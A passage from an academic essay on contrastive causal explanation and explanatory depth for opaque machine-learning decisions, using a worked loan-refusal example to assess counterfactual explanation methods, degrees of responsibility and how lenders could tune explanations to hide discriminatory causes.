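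The two comparisons differ more sharply when chance is involved. Suppose the bank decided all applications with 60 to 63 points by drawing lots, and Sara lost. According to Lewis, nothing can explain why a chance process had one result rather than the other, since exactly the same history would have led to her winning. By Woodward's test, though, her income is a cause, because with an income of 64 she would have avoided the draw and been certain to get the loan. Both facts are useful to Sara, who learns that no detail on her form separated her from the winners and how she could have avoided the draw.

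### Comparing two people

Refused applicants often compare themselves with someone else. Suppose Omar's form is identical to Sara's except for his savings of 24, which bring him to 64 points and get him a high-rate loan. Sara asks why the bank refused her when it accepted him. This question differs from why the bank refused her rather than giving her a loan. Khalifa, who defends the view that explanation is contrastive, notes that explaining why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry takes a very different answer from explaining why Jane did well in chemistry rather than in biology.

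The two outcomes in Sara's new question are compatible, since the bank could have accepted both applicants. Lipton discusses a similar medical case, in which Smith developed paresis, a brain disease caused by syphilis, and Jones did not. Untreated syphilis explains the contrast if only Smith had it, but not if both men did, even though it is still a cause of Smith's illness. Lipton thinks that we are really interested in Smith in such cases, and that Jones stands in for a Smith who stayed healthy. We are asking how Smith's past would have differed if he had not become ill, keeping it fixed wherever it resembles Jones's. This has the advantage of holding every similarity fixed, including those the questioner does not know about.

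Omar has the same income, debt and region as Sara and also lacks a guarantor, so comparing her with him leaves savings as the only answer. That answer is correct but can mislead her, because her income and debt also caused her refusal and are left out only because Omar shares them. If the bank chooses whom to compare her with, it can leave any input out of the answer by choosing someone who shares it. If it chose an accepted applicant who differed from her only in having a listed region and a guarantor, those two inputs would be the whole explanation.

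Miller formalizes both kinds of question using Halpern and Pearl's structural models. These consist of variables and, for each variable that depends on others in the model, a function that determines its value from theirs. Miller calls "why P rather than Q?" a counterfactual question because Q is a hypothetical foil. He calls "why P here but Q there?" a bi-factual question because both P and Q happened. In this case, he calls Q the surrogate.

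For both counterfactual and bi-factual questions, Miller defines a contrastive cause as a pair of values for the same variables. The first value must be a cause, or part of a cause, of the actual output, and the second must be a cause, or part of a cause, of the other output. In a counterfactual question, the second condition must hold in some hypothetical situation that the model allows. In a bi-factual question, it must hold in the second actual case. The two values must also differ, which formalizes Lipton's condition, and the pair must include as many variables as the other conditions permit.

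Miller gives the example of a program that classifies small creatures by their features. A bee has six legs, a stinger, five eyes, compound eyes and four wings. A fly has the same legs and eyes but no stinger and two wings. Any combination that matches no creature on the list gets the label "unknown". If we ask why the program labelled something a bee rather than a fly, the contrastive causes are the stinger and the number of wings. Having six legs is a cause of the label "bee", since with five legs the label would have been "unknown", but it does not help explain why the label was not "fly".

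The intervention test gives nearly the same result. Removing only the stinger gives a four-winged creature with no stinger, which is "unknown". Removing only two wings also gives "unknown". It takes both changes to produce a fly, so the stinger and wings are parts of a single cause. If the foil were "unknown", each of the five features would be a cause on its own.

With Omar as the surrogate, Miller's definition correctly gives the pair "savings of 20, savings of 24". It works less well when two people differ in several ways. Petra has an income of 50, savings of 34 and a debt of 200, so she too has 64 points and a high-rate loan. Sara's income of 60 is a cause of her refusal, and Petra's income of 50 is a cause of her acceptance, because with an income of 49 she would have had only 63 points. The two incomes differ, so "income of 60, income of 50" satisfies Miller's conditions. But Sara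 would have been further from a loan with Petra's income. The difference in savings explains the different results, which the difference in income makes more surprising. Lipton had said that his own account left open, among other questions, what an explanation requires when several differences work against each other. For a model like the bank's, it would be sensible to report also whether each difference raised or lowered the score.

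Miller also covers cases in which the two outputs came from different models. Suppose the bank raised its loan threshold from 60 points to 64 last month, and Sara applied with the same form before and after the change. She got a loan the first time and was refused the second. Her inputs were identical, so they can't explain the difference. Miller's general definition allows a contrastive cause to include the functions in the model as well as the values of the variables, so the bank could cite the new threshold. Under Baron's definition, which only allows inputs as causes, the bank could tell Sara that an income of 64 would have got her a loan this month, but not why an income of 60 was enough before. Miller knew of no work in explainable AI on bi-factual questions when he revised his paper, although doctors in one study had asked to see past patients with similar complaints and different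 diagnoses.

### Alternatives to the cause

The cause can need a contrast too. McDonnell retells an example by the philosopher Stephen Yablo about Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at all red patches and nothing else. Someone shows her a scarlet patch and she pecks. We could say she pecked because the patch was scarlet, because it was red or because it was coloured. Most people prefer "red", because "scarlet" wrongly suggests that she would not have pecked at a crimson patch, and "coloured" wrongly suggests that she would have pecked at a blue one.

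The preference depends on which patches could have appeared. If the laboratory has only scarlet and transparent patches, neither of the other answers is misleading, since Sophie could not have been shown a crimson or blue one. McDonnell takes this to show that the surroundings can make an explanation better or worse even when what happened between Sophie and the patch stays the same. Stating the contrast removes the ambiguity. Showing Sophie a scarlet patch rather than no patch explains why she pecked, but showing her scarlet rather than crimson does not.

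The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes three ways philosophers have built contrasts into causation itself. The contrast can apply to the effect, to the cause, or to both. Jonathan Schaffer proposed the third option in 2005. Weber and De Bal, who find it useful in law, genetics and physics, quote it as "c rather than C* causes e rather than E*", where C* and E* are sets of alternatives.

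Sara's savings show why both are necessary. Having 20 rather than 24 caused a refusal rather than a high-rate loan. Having 20 rather than 22 did not, because with 22 she would have scored 62 points and still been refused. Having 20 rather than 24 also did not cause a refusal rather than a low-rate loan, because she would have needed 40 for that. Baron's shorter statement that savings were a cause is true, but it leaves out which other values would have produced the foil.

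Whether an input is a cause also depends on which values count as possible. In the table, debt is a cause of Sara being refused rather than given a low-rate loan only because clearing the whole 200 brings her to exactly 80 points. If the bank took applications only from people with some debt, zero would not be a possible value, and debt would no longer be a cause with that foil. Someone who applies Baron's test therefore has to specify the range of each input as well as the foil.

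Yablo's example also suggests how the bank should word its reasons. "Because your income was 60" is too specific, like "scarlet", since an income of 61 would have made no difference. "Because you have an income" is too general, like "coloured". "Because your income was under 64, given your other figures" is like "red", and Sara can learn from it which incomes would have changed the result.

### Choosing the foil

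People usually ask contrastive questions when they expected something else, and Miller describes the foil as showing what the questioner does not know. A bank that writes its refusal letters before applicants ask anything has to guess the foil. Suppose it correctly tells Sara that she would have qualified for its low-rate loan with an income of 80. If she would happily have taken the high-rate loan, she may conclude that she needs another 20 in income when 4 would be enough. The letter also leaves out her region.

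The mistake may be deliberate. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that an institution could choose explanations to discourage people from questioning a decision, and they want explanations to take the form of a dialogue. The bank could start by letting Sara name her own foil. With only three possible outputs, it could instead answer for both foils, which would add one line to the letter. When a model has thousands of possible outputs, answering for every foil is impractical, and asking the person is the only reasonable way to choose one.

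Choosing a foil is harder when the model outputs a continuous score. If the bank's model reported only Sara's 60 points and left the decision to a loan officer, Baron's test would have no obvious foil. Asking "Why 60 rather than 61?" would count any input that can move the score by a single point as a cause. A range works better, as when McDonnell imagines an applicant who gets a small, expensive loan and asks why it was not larger and cheaper. But someone has to decide where the range begins. If the officer lends to everyone with 64 points or more, that rule sets the cutoff. A judge who reads a risk score alongside other evidence may have no such cutoff.

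With scores, it may be more useful to ask about amounts, as a feature attribution does. A feature attribution also has a foil, though its reader may not realise it. Sara's compared her with the bank's average applicant. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that such methods leave open the question "the contribution compared to what?" A salary cannot be switched off, so the method has to compare it with some other salary, and there is no single right choice. In images, comparing each pixel with grey makes grey pixels appear to have no effect, just as Sara's average savings scored 0. If Sara were compared with Omar instead, her savings would score −4 and everything else 0. Both sets of scores are correct, and whoever chooses the comparison decides which set Sara sees.

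### Whether every explanation has a foil

Some philosophers deny that contrasts add anything. Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", which is an ordinary question about a longer statement. Mittelstadt and colleagues report that David-Hillel Ruben doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive, and adds that traditional theories of explanation could account for them even if they were.

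Lipton uses the example of a race to argue against views like Temple's. Suppose Johnson beat Christie and Williams, and that Johnson and Williams run especially well at high altitude while Christie does not. The altitude may explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why he won rather than Williams. If explaining a contrast meant explaining Johnson's victory and then noting that it ruled out anyone else's, any explanation of one contrast would also explain the other. Miller adds that we can answer a contrastive question without knowing enough to answer the longer question. Someone who knows only that the creature has four wings can say why the program called it a bee rather than a fly, but not everything that made it a bee.

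These replies show that contrastive questions have their own answers, but not that every question is contrastive. Lewis also accepts plain why-questions, and uses them to explain how a chance event can have causes even though nothing explains why it happened rather than its alternative. Räz gives examples from machine learning. If a model is simple enough, a description of the whole model can completely answer someone who asks why they got a certain prediction, without any foil. Sara could use the bank's formula to work out both columns of the table and the answer for any other foil. Another example is a person who asks which inputs the model used. If Sara learns that the bank recorded her savings as 2 instead of 20, she learns something relevant to her refusal without comparing it with another outcome.

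A defender of contrasts can answer the second example. A wrong figure explains a refusal only if the right one could have changed the decision. A wrong title on Sara's form, for instance, would explain nothing. She therefore has to compare outputs to know that the error matters. The first example is a bigger problem for a claim about all explanation than for Baron's proposal, which concerns models that are opaque to the person affected. When nobody can take in the whole model, an explanation can cover only some of its behaviour, and the foil determines which part.

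Räz's other objection does affect Baron. A contrast narrows the range of acceptable answers and may exclude what needs explaining. When Sara asks which changes to her inputs would have got her a loan, she takes the model for granted. She might do better to ask why the bank uses this model instead of another, particularly if a simpler one would predict repayment equally well. That question also has a foil, but it is a different model. The answer would have to come from the bank's data and its reasons for choosing the model, which no list of causes drawn from Sara's form could include.

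## Partial, full and deeper understanding

Baron's two grades of causal understanding are far apart, because partial understanding requires only one correctly identified cause and full understanding requires all of them with no mistakes. Almost anyone who learns something true about a refusal will have partial understanding, and the definition does not rank the people who have it.

Suppose two of Sara's friends try to work out why the bank refused her rather than giving her a high-rate loan. Nadia says it was her income. Ivo says it was her income, her savings and her title. Both have partial understanding, although Ivo knows more than Nadia and is wrong about the title. We can compare them by counting. Five of the six inputs helped to cause the refusal: income, savings and debt individually, and region and guarantor together.

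| Inputs named | Share of named inputs that are causal | Share of the five causal inputs named |
|---|---|---|
| Income (Nadia) | 1 | 1/5 |
| Income, savings, title (Ivo) | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| All six | 5/6 | 1 |

Nadia scores higher on the measure in the middle column, which favours naming only what one is sure of, while Ivo scores higher on the other, which favours naming a lot. Someone who knows nothing about the model can get a perfect score on the second measure by naming every box on the form. Full understanding requires a score of 1 on both measures.

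Neither measure determines who is better off. Ivo's mistake could lead Sara to complain that the model is prejudiced against people without doctorates, when it is not. Sara could also fail to learn, because of Nadia's omission, that another 4 in savings would have been enough.

The last column also depends on what counts as one input. If the form asked for salary and bonus separately and the model added them together, the bank's decisions would be the same, but there would be six causal inputs, and someone who named only salary would score 1/6. In Baron's proposed lists, region and guarantor would be two parts of a single cause, so there would be four causes and Nadia would have found a quarter of them. His definition leaves it unclear whether someone who names only region, which is part of a cause, has partial understanding.

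Full understanding may also require more information than anyone can take in. Baron accepts that a complete list of causes could be very long, and suggests giving people a searchable database. Sara could then look up her region without reading the rest. But he defines identifying a cause as having a true belief about it, so the database alone would not give Sara full understanding, because she has no beliefs about entries she has never looked up.

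### The strength of a cause

Counting causes treats them all alike, though Sara's income could have got her a loan by itself and her region could not. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure this difference with the degree of responsibility, which is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause in question. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, any of the six supporters could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five voters would have to switch sides before any one of the remaining votes could change the result, so k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

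| Input | Other changes needed first | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Income | none | 1 |
| Savings | none | 1 |
| Debt | none | 1 |
| Listed region | guarantor | 1/2 |
| Guarantor | listed region | 1/2 |
| Title | never decisive | 0 |

The strength of a cause is distinct from how well someone understands its effect. A person who knows how all eleven people voted, and that the majority wins, understands the 11–0 result completely, although every cause of it was weak.

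The two could still be connected if missing a strong cause counted for more than missing a weak one. Suppose we weight each input by its degree of responsibility, so that the weights add up to 4. Someone who names everything except region and guarantor then scores 3/4 instead of 3/5, and someone who misses only income scores 3/4 instead of 4/5. This seems reasonable if Sara wants a loan, because changing a strong cause alone could have got her one. It may also fit how people think. Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that degree of responsibility agrees, at least qualitatively, with how people allocate responsibility.

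The weights can be badly wrong for someone who wants to contest a decision. In the earlier case, 3 of the 4 points Sara lacked were a deduction for her ethnicity, yet ethnicity has a degree of only 1/2, so overlooking it would count half as much as overlooking income. The same problem arises with McDonnell's applicant, whom the bank would have refused for either a short contract or their ethnicity. Each factor gets 1/2, and if the bank added a third sufficient reason for refusal, each would get 1/3. A bank could make discrimination look less important by finding more reasons to refuse the same people. Chockler and Halpern note that under American tort law, one wrongdoer's responsibility often is not reduced when another also caused the injury.

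The degree of responsibility also does not depend on the size of a change. Sara's income would have had to rise by 4 and her debt to fall by 40, yet both get 1. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) also objects that the degree does not depend on how many groups a factor belongs to. Suppose the bank gave its 4 points to applicants who had a listed region and either a guarantor or an employer's reference. Region, guarantor and reference would all get 1/2, even though both ways of getting the bonus require the region. If we divided the credit for the bonus by Shapley values, region would get 2/3 and the others 1/6 each.

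Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, applies these ideas to machine learning by treating the degree of responsibility as a kind of feature attribution. In an example with four yes-or-no inputs, changing the first input alone changes the output, so its score is 1. Changing the second makes a difference only once the third and fourth have changed, so its score is 1/3. One can calculate these scores by running the model without looking inside it, but Bertossi notes that the calculation is intractable in general, even when every input is yes-or-no.

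Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, replace the fixed fraction with an average. Their method samples many combinations of factors to change, factors to hold fixed and alternative values, and estimates how much the outcome depends on a given factor across all of them. The analyst can give unusual circumstances less weight. They prove that, under certain conditions, a factor's score is above zero exactly when it is a cause under Halpern's definition, so the score measures degrees of causation without changing which factors are causes. For Sara, the method could give income and debt different scores when the foil is a low-rate loan, since many applicants have an income of 80 but perhaps few have no debt. However, the scores depend on the analyst's weights, so Sara would have to trust the bank's choice of weights.

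### How the output depends on its causes

Two people can name the same causes of an output and still differ in how well they understand it. Suppose Sara learns that income, savings, debt, region and guarantor caused the output and that title did not. By Baron's definition, she has full understanding. Her sister knows all this and also knows the bank's formula. Only her sister could have warned her against spending her savings on her debt, because Sara knows that both inputs matter but not how much. Understanding can also be deep but partial, as when someone knows exactly how the model uses income but nothing about the other inputs.

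Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, call the difference explanatory depth. On their view, an explanation includes a generalization that relates the thing explained to the factors it depends on, and lets us work out what would have happened if those factors had been different. A deeper explanation answers more of these what-if questions. Their example is a formula that predicts a plant's height from the amounts of water and fertilizer it receives. The formula explains only a little because it holds only in a narrow range of conditions. It would fail if someone poured all the season's water on the plant on the last day, whereas a theory of how plants grow would still apply.

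They describe several ways one generalization can be deeper than another. It can be more accurate over the same range of changes, or hold over a wider range. It can also include factors that the other took for granted, which they consider perhaps the most fundamental improvement. Galileo's law relates how long an object falls to how far it falls, but only near the surface of the earth. Newton's laws include the mass and radius of the planet, so they also cover a fall on Mars.

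Sara's case has similar steps. "With an income of 64 you would have got a high-rate loan" covers one income. "With your other figures as they are, you need an income of at least 64 for a loan" covers every income. "With your debt as it is, your income and savings must add up to at least 84" also covers changes in savings, but leaves out the bonus for region and guarantor. The whole formula covers every possible form.

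Hitchcock and Woodward add that depth "is not one-dimensional", because an explanation can improve in one of these ways while getting worse in another. A theory of plant growth may cover many more conditions than the simple formula but predict the height of ordinary, well-watered plants less accurately. Explaining an opaque model can involve a similar choice between a short rule that is accurate for people like Sara and a broader rule that gets her case slightly wrong.

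### Counterfactuals without a rule

Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, argues that a counterfactual on its own does not explain anything. Suppose a baseball breaks a window. A short answer to why the window broke is that it would have survived if the ball had been slower. A longer answer adds the rule that glass breaks when something hits it above a certain speed, and the fact that this ball was faster than that. Buijsman thinks the longer answer is clearly better, and that the short one explains something only because it suggests the rule.

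His evidence is a counterfactual that suggests no rule. If the earth had been sufficiently heavier, the window would not have broken. This is true, because stronger gravity would have pulled the ball to the ground before it reached the window. But a listener who doesn't work that out learns very little about why the window broke. Similarly, when a bank tells an applicant that a higher income would have got her a loan, she fills in a rule about income and loans, and it may be the wrong one, especially if the model responds to income irregularly.

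*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) illustrates the same risk with an applicant who is told to raise her account balance to $14,000. With a complex model, a slightly higher balance may not work, although she will naturally assume that it would.

White and d'Avila Garcez reach a similar conclusion, also from Woodward's theory. They call counterfactuals by themselves "at best, shallow causal explanations", because counterfactuals leave out how important each cause is, how the output changes with it and how causes interact. Mr Jones, who learned that a salary of $35,000 would have got him his loan, does not know whether a smaller rise would have changed the model's output at all, or whether $34,000 would have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA. White and d'Avila Garcez therefore want an explanation to combine counterfactuals with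 an equation that approximates the model for people like him. Their method, CLEAR, fits such an equation and reports its errors. For one person in a census dataset, the equation predicted that being married would change the model's output to 0.61, and the actual output was 0.57.

They also concede that a bank customer may need only a bar chart of the most important inputs and a few counterfactuals. Such an explanation would not include an equation, so it would not be satisfactory by their standard.

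The heavier earth example is a good objection to treating every true counterfactual as a good explanation, but it does not show that a counterfactual without a rule explains nothing. Someone who believes the counterfactual learns that the earth's mass made a difference, which is all that Baron requires for partial understanding. The example suggests that this requirement is very low. Buijsman's own minimum is not much higher. He asks for a generalization that fits the actual case and at least one case with a different output, and "refusal at 60, loan at 64" could count as one. Hitchcock and Woodward would exclude it, since they suggest that an explanatory rule should hold throughout some range around the actual values. They compare a rule that is right only at scattered points to a stopped watch, which is right twice a day.

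### What makes a rule deep

The depth of an explanation depends on more than how many what-if questions it answers. A table listing every possible form with its output would answer every such question about the bank's model, but Buijsman agrees that it would be a poor explanation, because the variables in such tables are usually too specific, such as the colours of individual pixels, and each table covers only one model.

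He wants the variables to be abstract, but only up to a point. One image classifier labelled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but labelled it correctly when the shovel was red or blue. "The picture is mostly yellow" would be a better explanation than a list of yellow pixels, because the label would probably stay the same if different pixels were yellow. But the variables must not be so abstract that they bring in irrelevant possibilities. Suppose Sophie, the pigeon trained to peck at red, also pecked when someone gave her food or tickled her chin. "She saw something red or got food or a tickle" covers more cases than "she saw something red", but is a worse explanation of why she pecked at a red patch.

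His other reason is more doubtful. One classifier recognised tench, a kind of fish, by the fingers in the picture, because its training photos usually showed someone holding the fish. Buijsman explains this by a strong correlation in the training data between an irrelevant feature and the right answer. He thinks this explanation is better because the same rule also explains why a hiring model rejects women for engineering jobs. Hitchcock and Woodward hold that depth comes from covering other possible states of the same system, not from covering other systems. The tench explanation already covers other states of the classifier, since it implies that training photos of tench without fingers would have produced a different one. Its application to a hiring model does not seem to improve anyone's understanding of the tench classifier. Buijsman leaves open which other models should count.

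Neither reason explains why the bank's formula is better than the table. The formula and the table have the same variables, cover the same model and are equally accurate. The obvious difference is that Sara could remember the formula. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, mentions a view on which understanding involves compression, meaning that a person can recover the facts from a compact representation instead of holding a long list of them. On this view, Sara's understanding depends on how many what-if questions she can answer from what she has grasped, which also explains why a database of causes is a poor substitute for understanding.

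### When someone simply understands

People often say that someone understands something without saying how well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plato and Aristotle had an exceptionally demanding notion in this area, whereas people today readily credit each other with fairly low-grade understanding. Philosophers who accept degrees of understanding therefore have to say how much is enough to count as understanding, and what makes one person's understanding better than another's.

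In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, Khalifa starts with principles for minimal understanding and for comparing two people's understanding, and derives the other grades from them. Other things being equal, a person understands better if they grasp more of the relevant explanations and the relations between them, or if their grasp is closer to scientific knowledge. This would rank Sara's sister above Sara, but it does not rank Nadia and Ivo. Ivo has grasped more but has also made a mistake, so other things are not equal.

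Wei has developed a formal logic for such comparisons, with numbered levels of understanding. Level 1 is minimal, level 2 is everyday understanding, some higher level is typical of scientists, and ideal understanding means reaching every finite level. A child who says that the sun's gravity keeps the earth in orbit may count as understanding in a classroom but not in a university seminar, where the same knowledge is held to a higher standard. The logic also ranks a vague explanation below the specific ones it combines. If lightning caused a forest fire, "lightning or arson" still counts as an explanation, but a lower-grade one, because it doesn't identify which. A refusal letter that gave "your income or your title" as the reason would have the same defect.

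Wei's logic lets the user decide what makes one standard higher than another, but anyone who meets a higher standard must also meet the lower ones. This requirement makes it hard to rank Nadia and Ivo if one standard is naming no false causes and another is naming at least two true ones. Nadia meets only the first and Ivo only the second, so neither standard can be higher than the other. Putting everyone on a single scale would require deciding how many omissions are as bad as one error.

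In *Understanding Phenomena*, Kelp defines maximal understanding of something as complete and maximally well-connected knowledge of it. The closer people come to that, the better they understand it. On this view, the threshold for counting as understanding it outright varies with the context, especially with what the person needs to be able to do. Alison Hills, whom Baron cites, also connects understanding with abilities, such as drawing correct conclusions about similar cases.

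Kelp's approach suits an affected person well, because the three purposes of explanation involve different tasks. If Sara wants to know whether a pay rise would get her a loan, she needs to know the rule for income but not the bonus for region. Baron's requirement of full understanding is too strict for this task. It makes sense for contesting a decision, but even there it can be too weak. To show that a deduction for her ethnicity accounted for 3 of the 4 points she lacked, Sara would have to know the size of the deduction, which even a complete list of causes would not include.

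## Whether counterfactual explanations reveal all the causes

Sara cannot run the bank's model herself, so what she learns about the causes of its output depends on how the bank explains it. If the bank gives counterfactual explanations, it has to search for them, and how it designs the search determines which causes she hears about.

### The search for the nearest change

Wachter and colleagues look for the set of inputs x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

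λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x stands for the person's actual inputs, f(x′) for the model's score on the new inputs x′, and y′ for the score she wanted. The squared term measures how far the new score is from the wanted one, and d measures how far the new inputs are from the actual ones. The number λ sets the weight of the squared term.

They suggest calculating d by dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation and adding up the results. For income, the median absolute deviation is the median distance of past applicants' incomes from the median income. A change of 10 therefore counts for less in an input that varies widely. Suppose the deviations at Sara's bank are 20 for income, 10 for savings and 30 for debt.

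| Input changed | Change needed for a high-rate loan | Median absolute deviation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Savings | 4 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Debt | 40 | 30 | 1.33 |

The nearest change is to income alone. No mixture of changes is nearer, because each extra point adds 0.05 to the distance if it comes from income, 0.1 if from savings and 0.33 if from debt.

The program starts with a small λ and raises it until the score is close enough to the target. When λ is 0.005, the program leaves Sara's form unchanged, because any change would add more to the distance than it would take off the weighted penalty for missing the target. It raises her income to 63.75 when λ is 0.1 and to 63.975 when λ is 1, and the income approaches 64 as λ grows. The bank then tells her that an income of 64 would have got her a loan, but doesn't mention savings or debt.

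Adding up the changes favours explanations that alter few inputs, which Wachter and colleagues wanted because such explanations are easier to understand. Squaring each scaled change first would spread the changes across more inputs. Sara's nearest counterfactual would then raise her income by about 3.1 and her savings by 0.8, and cut her debt by 0.7. The choice of distance also affected the explanations of their law-student network, which has three inputs: earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race. For the same network, the counterfactuals for all five students in their example changed the earlier grades when distances were squared, but none did with the distance they recommend. A student who saw only the recommended version could not tell from it that earlier grades mattered.

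### Does the search report only real causes?

Baron's causal certification is a guarantee about an explanation method. A method has basic certification if it always reports real causes, and complete certification if it always reports all of them.

Checking a single explanation means applying the intervention test to each input its counterfactuals change, and then to each input they leave alone. The counterfactuals in Sara's explanation change only income, which passes the test, so the explanation reports a real cause. But savings and debt also pass, so the explanation is incomplete because it omits them. Certifying the method takes a general argument, because the guarantee has to cover every explanation the method might give.

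Basic certification fails if each input has to pass on its own, because a true counterfactual may change inputs, such as region and guarantor, that affect the output only when changed together. Baron allows a group of inputs to count as a single variable. Every true counterfactual then passes automatically, because the change it describes is an intervention on the group, and that intervention produces the foil.

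But title would also pass if the bank told Sara that she would have got a loan with the title Dr and an income of 64. If we require that no smaller group changes the output, basic certification holds only when the search never returns an unnecessary change like this one.

An exact search for the nearest counterfactual cannot return one with an irrelevant change, such as changing Sara's title from Ms to "Dr". Changing the title back would leave the loan in place and bring the form closer to her actual one, so the form with "Dr" was not the nearest. By the same reasoning, the changes in a nearest counterfactual always meet Chockler and Halpern's condition against irrelevant conjuncts. They need not meet the simple repair, which lets the smaller group take any values. With squared distances, the nearest counterfactual for Lena, the applicant with an income of 30, would cut her debt by about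 6, although her debt is not part of a cause under the simple repair.

In practice, searches for counterfactuals are approximate and return many changes that aren't needed to get the new output. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, ran a public implementation of Wachter's method on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets. Their models were small neural networks and tree ensembles, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. The method changed about 20 inputs on average, while a minimal group for the same predictions had about 2. For 99% of its counterfactuals on tree ensembles, one could undo some of the changes, typically about half, and still get the new output. For 8% of the predictions on tree ensembles and 11% on networks, the method found no counterfactual that gave the new output when run through the model.

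These figures may understate how well the method works, because the experimenters used it to find inputs that the model would classify with complete certainty, which takes larger changes than just crossing the threshold. A redundant change can also involve a real cause. If the bank told Sara that she would have got a loan with an income of 64 and savings of 24, one of the changes would be unnecessary, but both inputs are causes. Still, she would need further tests to distinguish that explanation from the one about "Dr".

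To filter out inputs that the model ignores, the bank can undo each change in turn and leave it undone if the output stays the same. This takes one run of the model for each changed input, and it would always remove title. Basic certification is therefore possible, but Baron's argument does not establish it for the searches people use.

### Causes that the search leaves out

Baron argues that counterfactual explanations are not guaranteed to reveal all the causes of a model's output. Suppose that changing one input would produce the foil, and that changing another would also produce it, but at a greater distance from the original input. Both inputs are causes, but a search for the nearest counterfactual returns only the first. Some explanations will still happen to include every cause.

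Other people's finances can affect which causes the search leaves out. If past applicants' debts had varied more, with a deviation of 400 instead of 30, cutting Sara's debt by 40 would have counted as a distance of only 0.1. The bank would then have told her about her debt and not her income, even if its model treated her exactly the same way.

Some methods try to make counterfactuals more practical by returning only changes that a person could make, which can leave out even more causes. Baron notes that such methods are almost guaranteed to omit age and race when those are causes.

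Wachter and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They write that if a counterfactual changes someone's race, then race affected the decision, but if it leaves race unchanged, race may still have mattered. With their recommended distance measure, the counterfactuals changed race for the two black law students but not for the three white students, even though the same network scored all five.

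They also suggest giving people several counterfactuals, found by starting the search from different random points. These searches may reach different answers, but for Sara's three financial figures there is only one answer to reach, an income of 64. The bank could find the other counterfactuals by forbidding changes to income and then to savings, but that amounts to looking for causes one by one.

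### A distance designed to hide race

Baron imagines a bank that takes advantage of this gap. Alex suspects, correctly, that the bank refused him a loan because of his race. The bank has designed its distance measure so that getting the loan by changing his race always counts as a bigger change than getting it some other way. Every counterfactual the bank gives him is true and is the nearest by that measure, but none of them involves race.

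Even the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend lets a bank hide a cause. The distance divides the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation. For a yes-or-no input, this deviation is zero unless applicants split exactly in half, because the majority all give the median answer. The bank therefore has to choose how far apart "yes" and "no" are, and a large enough number will keep the input out of every explanation.

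A lender can also keep gender out of an explanation by choosing between ordinary distance measures. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) describe a woman who is refused a loan by a model, and whose lender could give her any of five counterfactuals. If the lender prefers to change as few inputs as possible, the best counterfactual changes her income and gender. If it prefers the shortest ordinary distance after rescaling the inputs, the best one changes her income, age and type of employment, but not her gender. The two are almost equally near, at 1.025 and 1.044, and the lender can compare the rankings before announcing which it uses. Hinns and colleagues find that auditors can seldom detect such choices, even with full access to the procedure.

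They define cherry-picking as giving a counterfactual that is not first in the lender's own ranking, and they assume that the ranking is sound. Baron's bank follows its ranking, so without that assumption, it has not cherry-picked by this definition. The intervention test would still expose the bank, because the test does not use a distance measure. An auditor changes Alex's race on the form, alone or together with other inputs, and sees whether the model approves the loan.

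### Two lists, and the cost of the first

Baron's remedy is to give people two lists, one of all the causes and one of practical changes. Sara's list of causes would include income, savings and debt as individual causes and region and guarantor as parts of one cause, and it would come with a guarantee that there are no others. Her list of practical changes might have a single item, saving another 4. Baron keeps the lists separate because a cause can be useless as advice. In his version of the example, Sara would have got a better result if she had been six years younger.

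He says someone would still have to show that computing all the causes is feasible. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ − 1 groups to test, which is 63 for Sara's 6 inputs and 1,048,575 for 20. Each group also has many combinations of values. If each of 20 inputs had 10 possible values, there would be 10²⁰ different forms, and a computer that ran the model a million times a second would take about three million years to try them all.

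Baron's procedure, taken literally, involves even more work. He considers every way of dividing the inputs into groups and tests each group in each division. There are 203 ways to divide 6 inputs and about 52 trillion ways to divide 20. But one test per group is enough, because the other inputs keep their actual values during the test however they are grouped.

Testing small groups first avoids many more tests. Once income turns out to be a cause by itself, no larger group that includes income can be a cause, because a cause can't contain a smaller group that changes the output. Six tests on single inputs identify income, savings and debt as causes. That leaves the three possible pairs among region, guarantor and title. One pair is a cause, which rules out the only group of three. Sara's full list of causes therefore takes 9 tests instead of 63.

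The saving is smaller for models whose output changes only when many inputs change together. Baron expects such models to be common because he relies on research that found single-input counterfactuals to be extremely rare. But in 2026, Ignatiev and colleagues found that changing one input was enough to change at least half of the predictions they studied. The results probably differ because Ignatiev and colleagues let an input take any value in its range, however far from its actual value, as Baron's test also does.

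### Proof instead of trial and error

To avoid trying values one by one, researchers in formal explainability translate a model into equations or logical formulas and pass them to a solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy the formulas or proves that there are none. A single query can then cover every combination of values for a group of features. For example, it could check whether any change to region and guarantor, with everything else fixed, would get Sara a loan.

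These researchers define a minimal contrastive explanation as a group of inputs that can change the output while the rest stay fixed, and contains no smaller group that can do so. If the foil is "any other output", these groups are exactly the causes on Baron's account with the simple repair. So computer scientists had already been computing the list of causes he asks for.

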